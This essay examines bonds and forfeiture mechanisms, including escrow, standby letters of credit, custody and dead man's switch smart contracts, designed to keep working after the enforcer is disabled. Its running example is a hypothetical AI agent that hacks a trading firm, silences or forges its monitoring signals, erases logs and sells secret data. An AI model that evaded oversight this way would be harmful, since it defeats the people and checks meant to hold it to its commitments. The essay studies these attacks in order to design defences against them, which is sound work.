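# Forfeiture mechanisms designed to survive incapacitation of the enforcer

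## Why a penalty must outlast the party that collects it

A bond is an asset that a party puts at risk as security for its good conduct. The party gets the asset back if it keeps the agreement and forfeits it after a breach, whether the asset then goes to the victim or to nobody. Bail works this way, as do the guarantees that building contractors lodge with their clients. A bond deters a breach only if somebody can still take it afterward, and a capable party may prevent that.

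Suppose a software agent lodges a $10 million bond with a trading firm and promises to keep the firm's order data secret. Selling the data would bring the agent $4 million, less than it would lose by forfeiting the bond. But the firm controls the account that holds the bond, its software watches for leaks, and its staff decide whether a leak has happened. An agent that can break into the firm's systems can stop the firm from detecting the leak, ruling on it or collecting the bond, and can sell the data within the same hour, so the bond no longer deters it even though the amount hasn't changed.

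The agent is the defector, the party that posted the bond and breaks the agreement. The firm is the enforcer, a term that covers people, institutions and programs. Incapacitation means any state in which the enforcer cannot act in time.

Enforcement consists of five functions: holding the bond where the defector cannot withdraw it, detecting that something has gone wrong, judging whether it was a breach and whose, ordering the forfeiture, and executing it by transferring or destroying the asset. The trading firm performs all five, so one intrusion is enough to compromise them all. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (Cochinescu, 2026) separates these functions in a supply-chain design. Companies publish signed claims about goods, and any observer can compile a proof that two claims contradict each other. The system takes a deposit only after a separate rule assigns blame, so detection does not always lead to forfeiture.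 When two different companies contradict each other, the proof shows that one of the claims is false but not which, so the system takes nothing and leaves the evidence for people to weigh.

Much recent writing on bonds for software agents proposes using a blockchain to hold the bond and enforce it. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers each keep a copy of and extend in batches called blocks. A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain that can hold assets and move them by its own rules, so it can keep a bond and pay it out without a bank clerk. On many blockchains, validators earn the right to vote on which blocks come next by locking up assets of their own, called their stake. The stake is itself a bond, and the network can remove it automatically on proof of certain offences, which is called slashing. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, suggests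 that similar penalties could suit AI agents, which respond less well than people do to vaguely worded rules. *The Agent Economy* (2026) goes further, arguing that the smart contract is the only means of enforcement because nobody can shame or imprison an agent. That overstates the case, since an agent may have an owner whom a court can reach. But where the contract is the only means of enforcement, its failure leaves no other way to collect the penalty.

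### The deterrence condition

Let G be the gain from breaking the agreement, C the size of the bond, and p the chance that somebody proves the breach when nobody interferes with the enforcer. Let s be the survival probability, the chance that forfeiture still executes after the defector has attacked the enforcer, and let a be what the attack costs. An attack on detecting or judging lowers s, so p keeps the value it has in quiet times. For a defector that weighs only expected gains and losses, defection does not pay when

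G ≤ p · s · C + a

and this has to hold for every attack open to the agent, including no attack at all (s = 1, a = 0).

If p is 0.9 in the example, then without an attack the agent expects defection to lose it 0.9 × $10 million = $9 million for a gain of $4 million, so it keeps its promise. If the agent can launch an attack that costs $1 million and cuts s to 0.2, the expected forfeiture falls to 0.9 × 0.2 × $10 million = $1.8 million. Adding the cost of the attack brings the expected loss to $2.8 million, so the agent expects to come out $1.2 million ahead by defecting.

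The firm can restore deterrence in three ways. It can demand a bond of about $16.7 million, which raises the agent's expected cost to the $4 million it stands to gain. It can keep the $10 million bond and harden the enforcement until s is 0.4 under the same attack, which raises the expected cost to $4.6 million (an s of one third would be just enough). Or it can raise the cost of the attack from $1 million to at least $2.2 million. If the attack reduces s to zero, a larger bond no longer helps, because the term containing C is zero whatever the size of C. The agent's only expected cost is then the cost of the attack, weighed against a gain of $4 million.

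The condition assumes that the defector keeps its gain even when it loses the bond. Cochinescu calculates the required bond with and without that assumption. If detection also reverses the gain, the bond must exceed G(1 − p)/p, which with these numbers is $0.44 million. If the gain cannot be recovered, as when the counterfeit part is already in the machine, the bond must exceed G/p, or $4.44 million. He recommends the second as the safer target, and it also suits stolen data, because a sale of data cannot be undone. Both formulas leave out s because his adversary can lie and collude but cannot suppress messages forever, so a valid proof eventually arrives.

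Other models make the same simplification. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) studies markets in which an AI agent can cheat its customers and start again under a new name. The cheating agent takes a share of the business that customers have entrusted to it, loses a stake proportional to that business, and pays a fixed cost to re-establish itself. The model assumes that cheating always leads to the loss of the stake. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents could deposit computing resources and forfeit them for violating a contract, but it leaves the mechanism to later work and assumes in its results that the rules are carried out faithfully. These choices are reasonable for papers about reputation and budgets, but they fix s at 1, so any deposit calculated this way is a minimum, and an attack on the enforcer will raise the amount needed.

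Demanding a bigger bond, the obvious response, has drawbacks. Gatta and colleagues note that staked assets cannot earn anything elsewhere, so a higher stake makes honest work less attractive too. An agent also cannot post more than it owns or can borrow. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, modelled offenders who spend money to lower their chance of being caught and fined, and found that the highest possible fine is then not necessarily the best. A bond has the same weakness, because an agent with more to lose has reason to spend more on disabling the enforcer.

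Suppose a second attack on the trading firm costs $3 million and leaves s at only 0.05. With the $10 million bond, its expected cost to the agent is $3.45 million, so the agent prefers the first attack, at $2.8 million. With the enlarged bond of $16.7 million, the second attack has an expected cost of $3.75 million. It is now the agent's best option, and defection is profitable again. The firm would need a bond of about $22.2 million to deter this attack, and it would have to know that no third attack exists. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) uses the same worst-case logic to measure deterrence. It divides the temptation of each possible deviation by how clearly that deviation shows up in observable outcomes, and the largest of these ratios sets the requirement for the whole system.

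### A certain penalty and a merely large one

In *Crime and punishment*, Becker (1968) treated the chance of conviction and the size of the punishment as separate quantities that a government can choose. The two are interchangeable for anyone who looks only at the expected loss, so a $10 million bond that the enforcer collects nine times in ten deters them as well as a $90 million bond that it collects one time in ten. Durlauf and Nagin hold the product of chance and size constant to see what each contributes.

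Evidence on crime suggests that people do not weigh the certainty and severity of punishment equally. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, concludes from reviews of the research that the certainty of apprehension deters more effectively than the severity of punishment, and the US National Institute of Justice, in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), calls the certainty of being caught "vastly more powerful". Many studies found no effect of severity, possibly because a severe punishment deters only once it is likely enough to be credible, a proposal by the criminologists Grasmick and Bryjak that Paternoster and Iovanni discuss. This evidence concerns human offenders, and a software agent that calculates expected values may respond differently.

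The case for certainty in bond design does not depend on psychology, however. The parties fix C when they sign, and the defector cannot reduce it afterwards, but the defector can try to reduce s. A design that combines a huge bond with a fragile enforcer therefore depends on the one quantity that the defector can influence.

Nuclear strategists met this problem in the 1950s. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) wrote, "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it." He was responding to a common view that even a few hydrogen bombs could do so much damage that attacking their owner would be insane. In one journalist's version, one side had ten thousand missiles with warheads and the other had ten bombs on ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter put the chance of one bomber surviving the attack at around one in a million, even if the bombers were dispersed and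 in strong shelters. The journalist had considered the size of the penalty but assumed that it would be delivered. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for any retaliating force: it must run stably and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, make and communicate the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, penetrate the defences and destroy the target. An attacker can study all six and exploit the one that the force is least able to clear.

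The five functions of enforcement form a similar chain, because forfeiture usually needs all five. If an attack leaves each function a 90 percent chance of working, and the chances are independent, s is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or about 0.59. At 72.5 percent each, s falls to the example's 0.2. The attacker can get the same result by leaving four functions alone and reducing the fifth to 0.2. Strengthening an already sound function therefore does little for s as long as a weaker one remains.

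Wohlstetter's first hurdle, peacetime operation, also has a counterpart in forfeiture mechanisms. He counted false alarms and accidents among its burdens, and a forfeiture mechanism that triggers too easily takes money from parties that kept their word.

### Five forms of incapacitation

An attacker can put an enforcer out of action in several ways, and a defence against one may do nothing against another.

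| Form | State of the enforcer | Functions it strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction | It no longer exists, or its keys and records are gone | Holding and executing; all five if one body performs them |
| Isolation | It works, but messages cannot get in or out | Detecting and ordering |
| Delay | It works, but finishes after the deadline | Judging, ordering and executing |
| Exhaustion | It runs out of money, staff or computing capacity | Detecting and judging |
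| Capture | The defector controls it | Any of the five, including holding |

The simplest way to incapacitate an enforcer is to destroy it. Whether this helps the defecting agent depends on what happens to the bond when nobody acts. If the bond returns to its owner by default, the agent escapes the penalty. Spare copies of the enforcer are the natural defence, but Wohlstetter's remarks on dispersing bombers apply to them. He compared the price of building and running one more base with the enemy's much lower price of delivering one more weapon. Similarly, a backup that costs the firm more to maintain than it costs the agent to destroy does little more than delay the agent.

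Isolation disables an enforcer without harming it. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* asked for the data processing and communications of the air defences to be hardened and dispersed along with the vehicles, because a defence cannot work if it cannot see or give orders. Some automated systems depend on very few observers. An optimistic rollup processes transactions away from the main blockchain and treats the results as correct unless someone objects within a set period. *Looking for Attention* (2025) points out that all the rollup's penalties presuppose at least one honest validator who is watching, has a reason to act and is ready to open a dispute. If only one such validator exists, cutting its connection leaves nobody to dispute a false result.

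An offender can escape a penalty through delay wherever the right to impose it expires. *Flood & Loot* (2020) describes an attack on the Lightning Network, a system for fast payments built on top of Bitcoin. The attacker sends many small payments between two of its own nodes through the victims' nodes, then refuses to settle. The victims must all claim their money on the Bitcoin blockchain at about the same time. The blocks fill up, and the attacker collects what the victims failed to claim before the deadline. A prototype worked against the Lightning software then in use, though on a local test network. *Mass Exit Attacks on the Lightning Network* (2022) mentions another attack, aimed at mechanisms that depend on a timely reaction, such as Lightning's penalty for cheating. The irregular timing of new Bitcoin blocks conceals the attacker.

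Longer deadlines help, but the sums at stake can be large enough to pay for a long obstruction. For the rollup Arbitrum, *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) considers a challenge period of one week, or about 50,000 blocks, in which an honest defender may need to place around 60 transactions. An attacker who kept them out would gain roughly $10 billion.

An attacker can exhaust an enforcer by filing false claims until its money runs out, because the honest side must pay fees and post a deposit for every dispute. *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) notes that a large number of malicious claimants can overwhelm an honest challenger. It proposes paying the winner of each round before the next one opens, so that the winnings finance further disputes and the number fought at once can roughly double each round. Starting from a single dispute, about ten rounds would deal with a thousand opponents.

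Capture is the most dangerous form of incapacitation because a captured enforcer keeps working. It can return the bond, acquit the defector, or report that all is well. It can also punish the innocent. Cochinescu concedes that a thief with an honest company's signing key could make the company forfeit its deposit by publishing two contradictory claims in its name, both with genuine signatures. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for an economy of AI agents governed by smart contracts, shows how capture could compromise a bond before anyone posts it. One of its agents translates the agreed rules into contract code. If an attacker controls both that agent and the service that compiles the code, *AgentCity* estimates a 50 to 70 percent chance that a hidden flaw would pass every check, including human review.

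The same design has the trading firm's problem on a smaller scale. The program that can halt a misbehaving service runs in the same environment as the service, and the blockchain's record lags behind by a quarter of a second to about six seconds. An attacker who controls that environment can produce the harmful output, suppress the signal to halt, and submit a result that looks compliant. *AgentCity* proposes fixing this with hardware that can prove what software is running, but leaves that to future work.

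## Escrow, standby letters of credit and segregated custody

The trading firm could let somebody else hold the bond. Three long-established commercial arrangements allow this, and they differ in whose asset is at stake and whose instructions the holder must follow.

In an escrow, the party posting the bond deposits its own asset with a third party, which releases it on conditions that both sides have agreed to. Lawyers call this third party, typically a bank or a law firm, an escrow agent. It is unrelated to the software agent in the example. Many escrow contracts allow release only on joint written instructions or a final court order. Under those terms, the defector can delay the forfeiture by refusing to sign, without attacking anyone.

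A standby letter of credit is a bank's own promise to pay a named beneficiary who presents the documents the letter specifies. The bank pays with its own money and then seeks repayment from its customer, so there is no deposit for the defector to withdraw.

Segregated custody leaves ownership with the party that posted the bond. That party pledges the asset to the beneficiary, and a custodian keeps it apart from the custodian's own property and from the pledgor's other assets. The parties often add a control agreement, which requires the custodian to follow the beneficiary's instructions without further consent from the pledgor.

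All three mechanisms relieve the firm of holding the bond and executing the forfeiture, but the firm must still detect the breach and, in most versions, order the forfeiture.

### From issue to payment

Article 5 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) and the *International Standby Practices* (ISP98) from the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) together govern many American standby letters of credit. The UCC is a model law, and every US state has enacted the 1995 revision of Article 5. ISP98 applies when the letter refers to it.

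Suppose the software agent's owner (the applicant) asks a bank (the issuer) for a $10 million standby letter of credit in favour of the firm (the beneficiary). Under ISP98 the letter binds the bank once it leaves the bank's control, even if the owner never pays the fee, and the bank cannot cancel it without the firm's consent. The letter sets the amount and expiry date, and should also state where and in what form the firm must present its demand.

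When the firm concludes that the agent has sold its data, it sends the bank a demand and, if the letter calls for one, a statement of default. Unless the letter prescribes the wording, the firm need only sign and date a statement that payment is due because an event described in the letter has occurred. The bank checks these documents against the letter and does not investigate the alleged sale.

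If the bank finds a defect in the papers, it must give notice promptly and no later than seven business days. Any notice within three business days counts as prompt. The notice must list every defect the bank relies on, and the bank cannot raise others later. If the papers comply, the bank pays at once and the owner must reimburse it. The bank need not tell the owner that a demand has arrived, so an owner who has defected may have no warning.

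The bank compares documents instead of judging whether a breach occurred, so careless drafting is dangerous. Under the ICC rules, a bank must disregard any condition that no document evidences and that it cannot check from its own records. A letter payable "only if data has leaked", with no certificate required, would therefore be payable on a bare demand. Requiring a document signed by the applicant creates the opposite problem. ISP98 advises against such a term, but the bank may not waive it if the letter contains one, so an applicant who defects can block payment by refusing to sign.

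### Independence and the fraud exception

The bank can ignore the dispute because its promise to pay is separate from the contract that the letter secures. In Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 5-103*, this independence principle covers the existence, performance and non-performance of that contract. Neither the agent's claim that it kept its word nor its owner's inability to reimburse the bank excuses the bank from paying.

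Courts make an exception for fraud. In *Sztejn v J Henry Schroder Banking Corporation*, Shientag (1941), a New York judge, considered an ordinary letter of credit, the kind that pays for goods. The buyer had ordered bristles and alleged that the seller had shipped fifty crates of cowhair and rubbish, with papers describing bristles. Shientag had to take the allegations as true at that stage, and he let the buyer's case proceed. But he kept the exception narrow. A complaint about poor quality would not have been enough, and the bank had learned of the fraud before paying. A third party that had bought the seller's payment order in good faith could still have collected.

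The modern rule is section 5-109 of the UCC, set out in the New York State Senate's *Fraud and forgery* (2014). Even where a document is forged or materially fraudulent, the bank must pay certain parties that gave value in good faith, such as a second bank that has already honoured its own promise under the letter. In other cases it may pay or refuse, so long as it acts in good faith. A court may order it not to pay only after making four findings:

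- The law on payment obligations that the bank has already accepted does not forbid the order.
- Anyone whom the order may harm has adequate protection against the loss.
- The applicant meets the state's usual conditions for such an order.
- The applicant is more likely than not to prove forgery or material fraud, and the party demanding payment is not one of the protected parties.

A defector can therefore sue to delay the enforcer, but it needs evidence and will often have to put up security. The applicant's main protection against an unjustified demand comes after payment. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 5-110*, a beneficiary that has been paid warrants to the applicant that the demand broke no agreement between them, so the applicant can sue to recover its loss, though the beneficiary has the money in the meantime.

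### When the beneficiary cannot make the demand

The bank will pay without the defector's consent, but only if it receives a complying demand before the letter expires. If an attack leaves the firm unable to deliver one in time, the agent keeps its $10 million. The bank has little reason to accept a late demand, because a bank that pays one without its customer's consent loses the right to reimbursement (LexisNexis, 2018). The bank can also refuse a demand for lateness even if it gave no timely notice of that defect.

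Under the ICC rules, if the place for presenting demands is closed on the last business day, the deadline moves to thirty days after it reopens. The firm, as beneficiary, gets no such extension if its own offices are out of action. An attacker may also benefit from destroying the original letter of credit, because if the firm must present it, the bank need not replace a lost one or waive the requirement.

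The agent can also choose when to defect. If it defects with 300 days left on the letter, it has to keep the firm silent for 300 days, but if it waits until the afternoon of the expiry date, a few hours are enough. The letter should therefore expire well after the agent's duties end. If it runs for an extra 90 days, an agent that defects on its last day of service must still suppress the demand for those 90 days.

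Under Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 5-106*, a letter without any term fixing its duration lapses after one year, and one described as perpetual lapses after five, so leaving out the expiry date doesn't solve the problem. Automatic renewal works better. The usual clause extends the letter each year unless the bank gives advance notice that it will stop, and often lets the beneficiary draw the full amount after receiving that notice. The firm can then miss a renewal date without losing its security. But if the bank sends the notice while the firm is incapacitated, nobody may be there to read it or draw. The clause also has to spell out how the extension works, because ISP98 disregards the word "evergreen" alone unless the context gives it a meaning.

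A firm that is still operating but needs more time can make an "extend or pay" demand, which asks the bank either to extend the letter's expiry date or to pay. ISP98 treats this as a full demand for payment, which the firm withdraws if the bank issues the extension. The bank will normally consult its customer, who must then choose between keeping the bond at risk and losing it now. A firm that suspects a leak can use this demand to avoid running out of time while it investigates, provided the letter doesn't require a statement of default that the firm cannot yet honestly sign.

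If the firm has collapsed, a successor may be able to draw on the letter of credit. The Illinois General Assembly's *810 ILCS 5/5-102* defines successors to include liquidators, receivers and trustees in bankruptcy. Under the New York State Senate's *Transfer by operation of law* (2014), section 5-113 of the UCC, a successor may sign in the old beneficiary's name without disclosing that it is a successor, or draw openly in its own name.

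ISP98 is stricter with a successor that draws in its own name. The bank may ask for official proof of the succession, a legal opinion and an indemnity, and it may suspend payment until they arrive. The demand must arrive by the expiry date, but these papers may arrive later. The larger difficulty is that succession depends on a legal event, such as a merger or a court appointment. A firm that an attacker has merely cut off from the network still exists and has no successor.

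A sturdier fix is to name a trustee with separate premises and communications as beneficiary from the start. Doing so after an attack is much harder. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 5-112*, the right to draw cannot be transferred unless the letter says so, and even then a bank may insist on seeing the original and verifying the signature. A trustee can present the demand, but it still has to learn of the breach. If all its information comes from the firm, an attack that silences the firm will also keep the trustee from finding out. The contract can instead make the trustee a human dead man's switch by letting it draw when the firm stops reporting.

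Under ISP98, a beneficiary's consent to cancel a standby is irrevocable once communicated, so an agent that captured the firm's correspondence might try to release its own bond. The bank may demand the original letter, verification of the signature and a legal opinion before it treats the letter as cancelled, but it has no duty to do so. The agent might also forge a demand and direct the $10 million to its own account. The agent's owner would reimburse the bank, but the owner and the agent together would have lost little. Section 5-108 of the UCC limits this attack, since a bank that pays on a forged beneficiary's signature still owes the real beneficiary. However, the firm must discover the forgery and present its own demand in time.

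### The Iranian letters of credit

The Iranian revolution of 1979 tested how standby letters of credit work when control of the beneficiary changes. American companies had contracted with the Shah's government, which wanted security for its advance payments and for the companies' performance. Under the customary structure described in the Second Circuit's *Rockwell International Systems, Inc. v. Citibank, N.A.* (1983), an Iranian bank gave the government a guarantee, and an American bank backed it with a standby letter in the Iranian bank's favour. After the government fell, the companies asked American courts to stop payment on the letters.

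A subsidiary of AT&T was the first to fail, in *Am. Bell Int'l, Inc. v. Islamic Repub. of Iran* (MacMahon, 1979). It had received $38.8 million in advance on a contract worth about $280 million, and about $30.2 million of the advance was still repayable on demand. The letter of credit required a statement mentioning the "Imperial Government of Iran Ministry of War". The demand named the new government's Ministry of Defense as that ministry's successor.

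MacMahon, a federal judge in New York, thought a full trial was unlikely to find that this discrepancy invalidated the demand. The United States had recognised the new government as the legal successor, and contract rights belong to the state whatever government represents it. He reasoned that otherwise a bank could refuse payment merely because an agency had been renamed. He also rejected the claim of fraud. Even if Iran had abandoned the contract, it might have done so for ordinary economic reasons, and the company had agreed to repay the advance regardless of cause. The judge refused to block the payment and pointed out that the bank risked losing assets in Iran and its credibility with other banks if it didn't pay.

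Later applicants did better. In *Harris Corp. v. National Iranian Radio & Television*, Hill (1982) upheld an order stopping payment on a $674,035 performance guarantee and the standby letter of credit backing it. Harris had delivered 138 of 144 radio transmitters when the revolution, and then American export controls, disrupted delivery. In June 1980 the Iranian bank sent an "extend or pay" demand, reporting that the broadcaster had declared Harris in default. The appeal court found that Harris could probably prove this declaration was an intentional misrepresentation, because the revolution appeared to have caused the contract to fail and the broadcaster had apparently admitted this in negotiations. The Iranian state now owned both the broadcaster and the bank, so the demand was "in some sense by Iran upon itself".

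The Second Circuit also kept the order against payment in place in *Rockwell*. The First Circuit did the same in 1984 in *Itek Corporation v. First National Bank of Boston*, where the contractor had been ahead of schedule when Iran's government collapsed. The district court had noted in *Itek Corp. v. First Nat. Bank of Boston* (1981) that the contract provided for the release of all guarantees and letters of credit on cancellation.

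The wording of the letters explains much of the difference between the first two results. American Bell had promised to return the money on demand, so the demand contained no accusation for American Bell to disprove. The guarantee in *Harris* required a declaration of default, and Harris had evidence that the declaration was false. For the trading firm, a letter payable on a bare demand is harder to block in court. It also exposes an honest agent to an unjustified call, and the agent's owner will charge for that risk or refuse to post the bond.

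The cases also show how a government can suspend a bank's promise to pay. The United States froze Iranian assets in November 1979. In 1982 the US Treasury still allowed courts to issue temporary orders against payment but temporarily barred final rulings, to leave room for negotiation. By then Iran had filed more than 200 claims over standby letters at the tribunal the two countries had set up. The *Harris* dispute was still at the temporary-relief stage 29 months after the demand.

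### Bankruptcy of the defector

A defector can also use bankruptcy law to delay collection. Filing under the US Bankruptcy Code triggers the automatic stay in section 362, which halts most efforts to enforce claims against the debtor or seize its property. The stay requires no finding by a judge, so a company that owns a defecting agent can obtain it merely by filing.

| Arrangement | If the party that posted the bond fails | If the holder fails |
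|---|---|---|
| Escrow | Its estate usually receives only its conditional right to get the deposit back | The deposit is safe if the holder kept it apart as trust property |
| Standby letter | The bank still owes payment from its own funds | The beneficiary has a claim on a failed bank, unless another bank has confirmed the letter |
| Segregated custody | The stay blocks seizure of the collateral, unless an exemption applies | The collateral stays outside the custodian's estate, if it is still there |

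Pledged collateral is the most exposed to the stay because the defector still owns it. The beneficiary keeps its priority over other creditors but must ask the court for permission to collect. A standby avoids this because American courts generally treat the letter and the money paid under it as outside the debtor's estate, as the Fifth Circuit did in *In re Compton Corp.* (1987). The bank must then seek repayment from the bankrupt customer.

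In *Compton*, an energy company had pledged collateral to a bank, which issued a standby to cover money the company already owed a supplier. The company's creditors forced it into bankruptcy the next day. The court allowed the bankruptcy trustee to recover from the supplier because the arrangement had favoured the supplier over the other creditors. A firm avoids this problem if it takes its bond before the agent owes it anything.

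Congress has exempted certain financial contracts from the stay. Under these safe harbours, qualifying parties to swaps, repurchase agreements and securities contracts may terminate the contract and take their collateral immediately. The exemptions depend on the kind of contract and often on the kind of party, and a promise to keep order data secret does not obviously fit any of them. If the parties labelled their bond agreement a swap, that label would be open to dispute.

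Disputes of this sort can stop even an independent trustee from paying out. Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that failed in September 2008, had sold notes whose terms moved investors ahead of Lehman in the queue for the collateral if Lehman defaulted. A New York bankruptcy judge ruled in 2010 that the clause was unenforceable because Lehman's own bankruptcy had triggered it. English courts upheld the clause, with the Supreme Court giving the final ruling in 2011. The trustee was solvent and held the collateral, but faced contradictory rulings on whom to pay. A forfeiture clause triggered by a breach of the agreement is more likely to be enforced than one triggered by bankruptcy.

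### Failure of the holder

A standby replaces the risk that the defector cannot pay with the risk that the bank cannot. Penn Square Bank of Oklahoma failed in 1982 with standby letters outstanding, and one beneficiary asked the federal deposit insurer to cover its claim. In *FDIC v. Philadelphia Gear Corp.* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a standby backed only by the customer's contingent promise to repay was not an insured deposit. A better defence is for a second bank to confirm the letter. Under the ICC rules, that bank adds its own promise to pay, as though it had issued a separate standby.

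Segregation is meant to protect the beneficiary when the custodian fails. Under section 8-503 of the UCC, a broker or bank does not own the securities it holds for its customers, to the extent that it needs them to meet the customers' claims, and its general creditors usually cannot reach them. But if the custodian holds fewer securities than its records show, the customers share the shortfall in proportion to their holdings.

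Customers may also have given up the protection by contract. Hedge funds that borrowed from Lehman's London subsidiary had often agreed to let it reuse their collateral to raise money for itself. Once it did, the fund no longer owned the asset and had only a claim against the subsidiary for its equivalent, and the subsidiary then became insolvent. English rules set no general limit on this reuse, while American rules limited a broker to reusing collateral worth 140 percent of what the customer owed it.

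The London subsidiary had also failed to segregate large amounts of client money that it should have held in trust. In 2012 a majority of the UK Supreme Court ruled that clients could share in the protected pool even if Lehman had never set their money aside. That helped those clients at the expense of the ones whose money Lehman had segregated correctly. In the United States, customers of Lehman's brokerage eventually recovered all their property, about $106 billion. The trading firm's agreement should therefore forbid any reuse of the collateral and let an outsider check that it is there.

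At QuadrigaCX, a Canadian cryptocurrency exchange, only the founder, Gerald Cotten, had access to customers' assets. He controlled the keys to the offline wallets where the exchange was supposed to store most of its cryptocurrency. He died in December 2018, and weeks later the exchange sought protection from its creditors. It owed about 76,000 customers some C$215 million. Ernst & Young, the court-appointed monitor, reported that staff mistakenly sent 103 bitcoin to the offline wallets in February 2019 and could not retrieve them.

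The wallets held almost nothing when Cotten died, so the lost keys were the smaller problem. A 2020 review by the Ontario Securities Commission attributed about C$115 million of the losses to his trading on the exchange under false names, with balances he had invented. He had also lost customers' assets on other exchanges and spent some on himself.

A bond in Cotten's care could have been stolen long before he died, while the customer's account still showed the full balance. Losing the key would have put any remaining assets out of reach of both the beneficiary and the party that posted the bond. That party would then have lost its bond whether or not it kept its promise, so the bond would have given it no reason to comply.

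## Dead man's switches and the default when nobody acts

The default state of a bond is what happens to it if every enforcer permanently stops acting. A standby letter of credit defaults to release, because if nobody draws on it, it expires and the party behind it keeps its money. A designer can choose the opposite default, where the owner loses the bond unless somebody acts to save it. This is a dead man's switch, a mechanism that acts when an expected signal stops arriving, as a train brakes when the driver lets go of the handle.

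Assume that the agent in the running example can cut the trading firm off for as long as it likes, at a cost of $1 million. If the bond defaults to release, s is zero and the agent pays $1 million for a gain of $4 million. If it defaults to forfeiture, silencing the firm costs the agent the attack and the whole bond, or $11 million. That is more than the $9 million it expects to lose by defecting and leaving the firm alone, because the firm would fail to prove one breach in ten. The agent now has a reason to keep the firm running. (Ethereum's inactivity leak also penalises silence, but the silence of the party that posted the stake.)

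### A time-locked bond, step by step

The agent's owner places a $10 million bond in a smart contract whose rules the owner cannot change afterwards. The deposit authorises the forfeiture, so nobody needs the owner's consent later. The firm keeps a private key for signing messages, and the contract stores the matching public key to check the signatures. The contract also stores a deadline, initially two weeks away. Every day the firm signs a short message, and each valid message resets the deadline to two weeks from then. If the messages stop for two weeks, the owner loses the bond.

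```
D        = 14 days
deadline = now + D
count    = 0
status   = ACTIVE

signal(n, recent_block, signature):
    require status == ACTIVE and now < deadline
    require n == count + 1
    require recent_block is less than one hour old
    require firm signed (this contract, "alive", n, recent_block)
    count    = n
    deadline = now + D

breach(proof):
    require status == ACTIVE and proof is valid
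    status = FORFEITED
    send bond to breach_destination

release(signature):
    require status == ACTIVE and end_date <= now < deadline
    require firm signed (this contract, "release")
    status = RELEASED
    send bond to owner

expire():                        # anyone may call this
    require status == ACTIVE and now >= deadline
    status = FORFEITED
    send small fee to caller
    send the rest to silence_destination
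```

The signal has to name a recent block so that an attacker can't reuse old messages or use ones the firm signed in advance. A smart contract runs only when somebody sends it a transaction, so if only the firm could call `expire`, silencing the firm would leave the bond stuck in the contract. The function is therefore open to everyone, and the fee gives strangers a reason to watch.

Release requires a signature because an automatic release could happen before the switch fires. Suppose the contract returned the bond automatically on 31 December. The firm sends a signal on 24 December, which moves the switch's deadline to 7 January, and the agent silences the firm on the 25th. The contract would then return the bond a week before the switch could fire.

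On Bitcoin, which supports only simpler programs, the parties can get a similar effect with a transaction signed in advance. They put the bond under joint control, so neither can move it alone. Before the deposit, both sign a transaction that forfeits the bond but can't be accepted by the network until a set date. The firm gives copies to several outsiders. To postpone the forfeiture, the parties sign a replacement with a later date, then move the bond to a new address, which voids the old transaction. If either side stops cooperating, the bond stays where it is, and any outsider with a copy can submit the forfeiture when its date arrives.

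### How long the deadline should be

If the deadline is short, ordinary outages will trigger the switch. Suppose the firm has two outages a year on average, their lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one day, and it sends signals so often that the gap between them doesn't matter.

| Deadline | Chance of a false forfeiture in a year | Expected yearly loss to an honest owner |
|---|---|---|
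| 1 day | 52% | $5.2 million |
| 3 days | 9.5% | $950,000 |
| 7 days | 0.18% | $18,000 |

These figures understate the risk of false firing with longer deadlines, since real interruptions include ransomware, insolvency and court orders, any of which can last for months. False firing also weakens deterrence, because an agent that expects to lose its bond anyway has less to protect. If f is the chance of a false forfeiture, the deterrence condition without an attack becomes G ≤ (1 − f) · p · C. With the one-day deadline, the right-hand side falls from $9 million to about $4.3 million over a year, barely above the agent's gain.

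A long deadline gives the defector time to commit a breach and hide it. If the deadline is seven days, the agent can silence the firm for six, sell the data, erase the access logs and then let the firm reconnect. The switch never fires, and the firm has to prove the breach from whatever evidence remains. A dead man's switch therefore protects only against silence that outlasts the deadline. Shorter attacks require a different defence, such as copying the logs every hour to somebody the agent cannot reach.

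### Four premises and their weaknesses

The argument for default to forfeiture runs as follows:

1. If the enforcer falls silent, the party that posted the bond is probably responsible.
2. The enforcer has no wish to fall silent while the agreement holds.
3. No outsider has a reason to silence it.
4. An attacker can stop the signal but cannot produce it.

Forfeiture on silence would then punish defectors and almost nobody else.

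Silence is ambiguous, however, and the better the switch deters attacks, the weaker silence becomes as evidence of guilt. If the switch deters every attack, every silence is an accident, and only innocent owners forfeit. A defender of the design can stop treating silence as evidence of guilt and treat forfeiture as a risk that the owner accepted in advance, whoever caused the silence. Owners would still have a reason not to attack the firm. But honest owners would lose their bonds whenever the firm went silent by accident, so they will want a higher fee or a smaller bond.

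A bigger problem arises if the firm receives the forfeited money, because it can then earn $10 million by sending nothing and blaming a power cut. It could also threaten to do this unless the owner pays it a smaller sum.

Outsiders may also have a motive to cause a forfeiture. A competitor of the agent's owner could spend $1 million taking the firm offline and cost the owner $10 million. If one firm's signals protected a hundred $10 million bonds, a single outage would forfeit $1 billion. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, raises the same danger for automated nuclear launch, which a third party might hack to start a war between its enemies.

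Forgery is the most serious problem for this argument. An agent inside the firm's systems can keep the signal going by copying the signing key, or by leaving the signing program running while it disables everything else. The contract then records the firm as healthy. Daily signatures from an automated server show only that the server works. The firm can keep the key in a separate device and have a person inspect the records before each signature, though the agent may be able to falsify the records too. Forfeiting the bond by default still helps, because impersonating a firm is usually harder than disconnecting it. If forgery is certain to save the bond, deterrence requires forgery to cost at least $4 million.

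### Where the forfeited bond should go

| Destination | Who profits from silence | What the victim gets |
|---|---|---|
| The victim | The firm, or whoever controls its account | The bond |
| A neutral party | That party | Nothing |
| Nobody, because the contract destroys the bond | No recipient, though the owner's rivals may benefit | Nothing |

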